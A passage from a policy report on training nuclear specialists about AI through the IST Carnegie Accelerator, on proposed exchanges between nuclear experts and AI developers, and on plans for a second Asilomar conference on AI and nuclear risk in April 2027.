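Training more people would help. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started a programme to teach nuclear specialists about AI while they stay in their jobs. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for it with a $400,000 grant, according to the institute's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026). Carnegie's grant description, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, says most nuclear experts in academia and civil society lack the technical fluency to assess how AI will affect their field.

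The two-year grant should fund training for 25 to 30 people a year. The top of OpenAI's salary range for one researcher is higher than the entire grant.

The Institute for Security and Technology chose 26 people for the first group from more than 100 applicants. Judging by the list in its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026), 14 of them work for the US government or military. Others come from national laboratories, NATO, the UN and think tanks. No one in the group comes from an AI company. *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra, 2026) describes the five days they spent in the San Francisco Bay Area in July. The rest of the programme consists of monthly online seminars and small group projects.

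A nuclear official can learn which questions to ask in a week with AI developers, but not enough to test models independently. The programme also focuses on how AI could affect warning systems, crises and arms control, so it is less useful to someone who has to judge whether a chatbot helps with proliferation.

Nuclear experts and AI developers should teach each other. After the week in the Bay Area, Murphy (2026) called for a shared understanding between AI developers and nuclear policymakers in *Two Black Boxes*. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, had suggested that nuclear experts help companies improve their safety policies and invite company staff to policy workshops and unofficial diplomatic talks. An AI company could go further by sending a few engineers to spend a week with former weapons inspectors, which would cost very little compared with the salaries it already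 pays.

### The plan for April 2027

CNS plans a second Asilomar conference for April 2027 with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, whose director gave the keynote at the first. The UN institute's involvement could make the process more acceptable to governments that would hesitate to join an American project.

The organisers also want to reach people who are not yet convinced that AI will change global security. They admit that many AI firms, investors and researchers do not see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

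In mid-2026 Shaw, Herzog and Potter wrote that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which they did not name, had endorsed the need for an ongoing Asilomar process. That endorsement commits a company to very little, since it does not have to accept the seven principles, show anyone an unreleased model or contribute money. In April 2027 the organisers could ask each company to endorse the fourth principle by name and to set a date for publishing its first assessment of nuclear risk.
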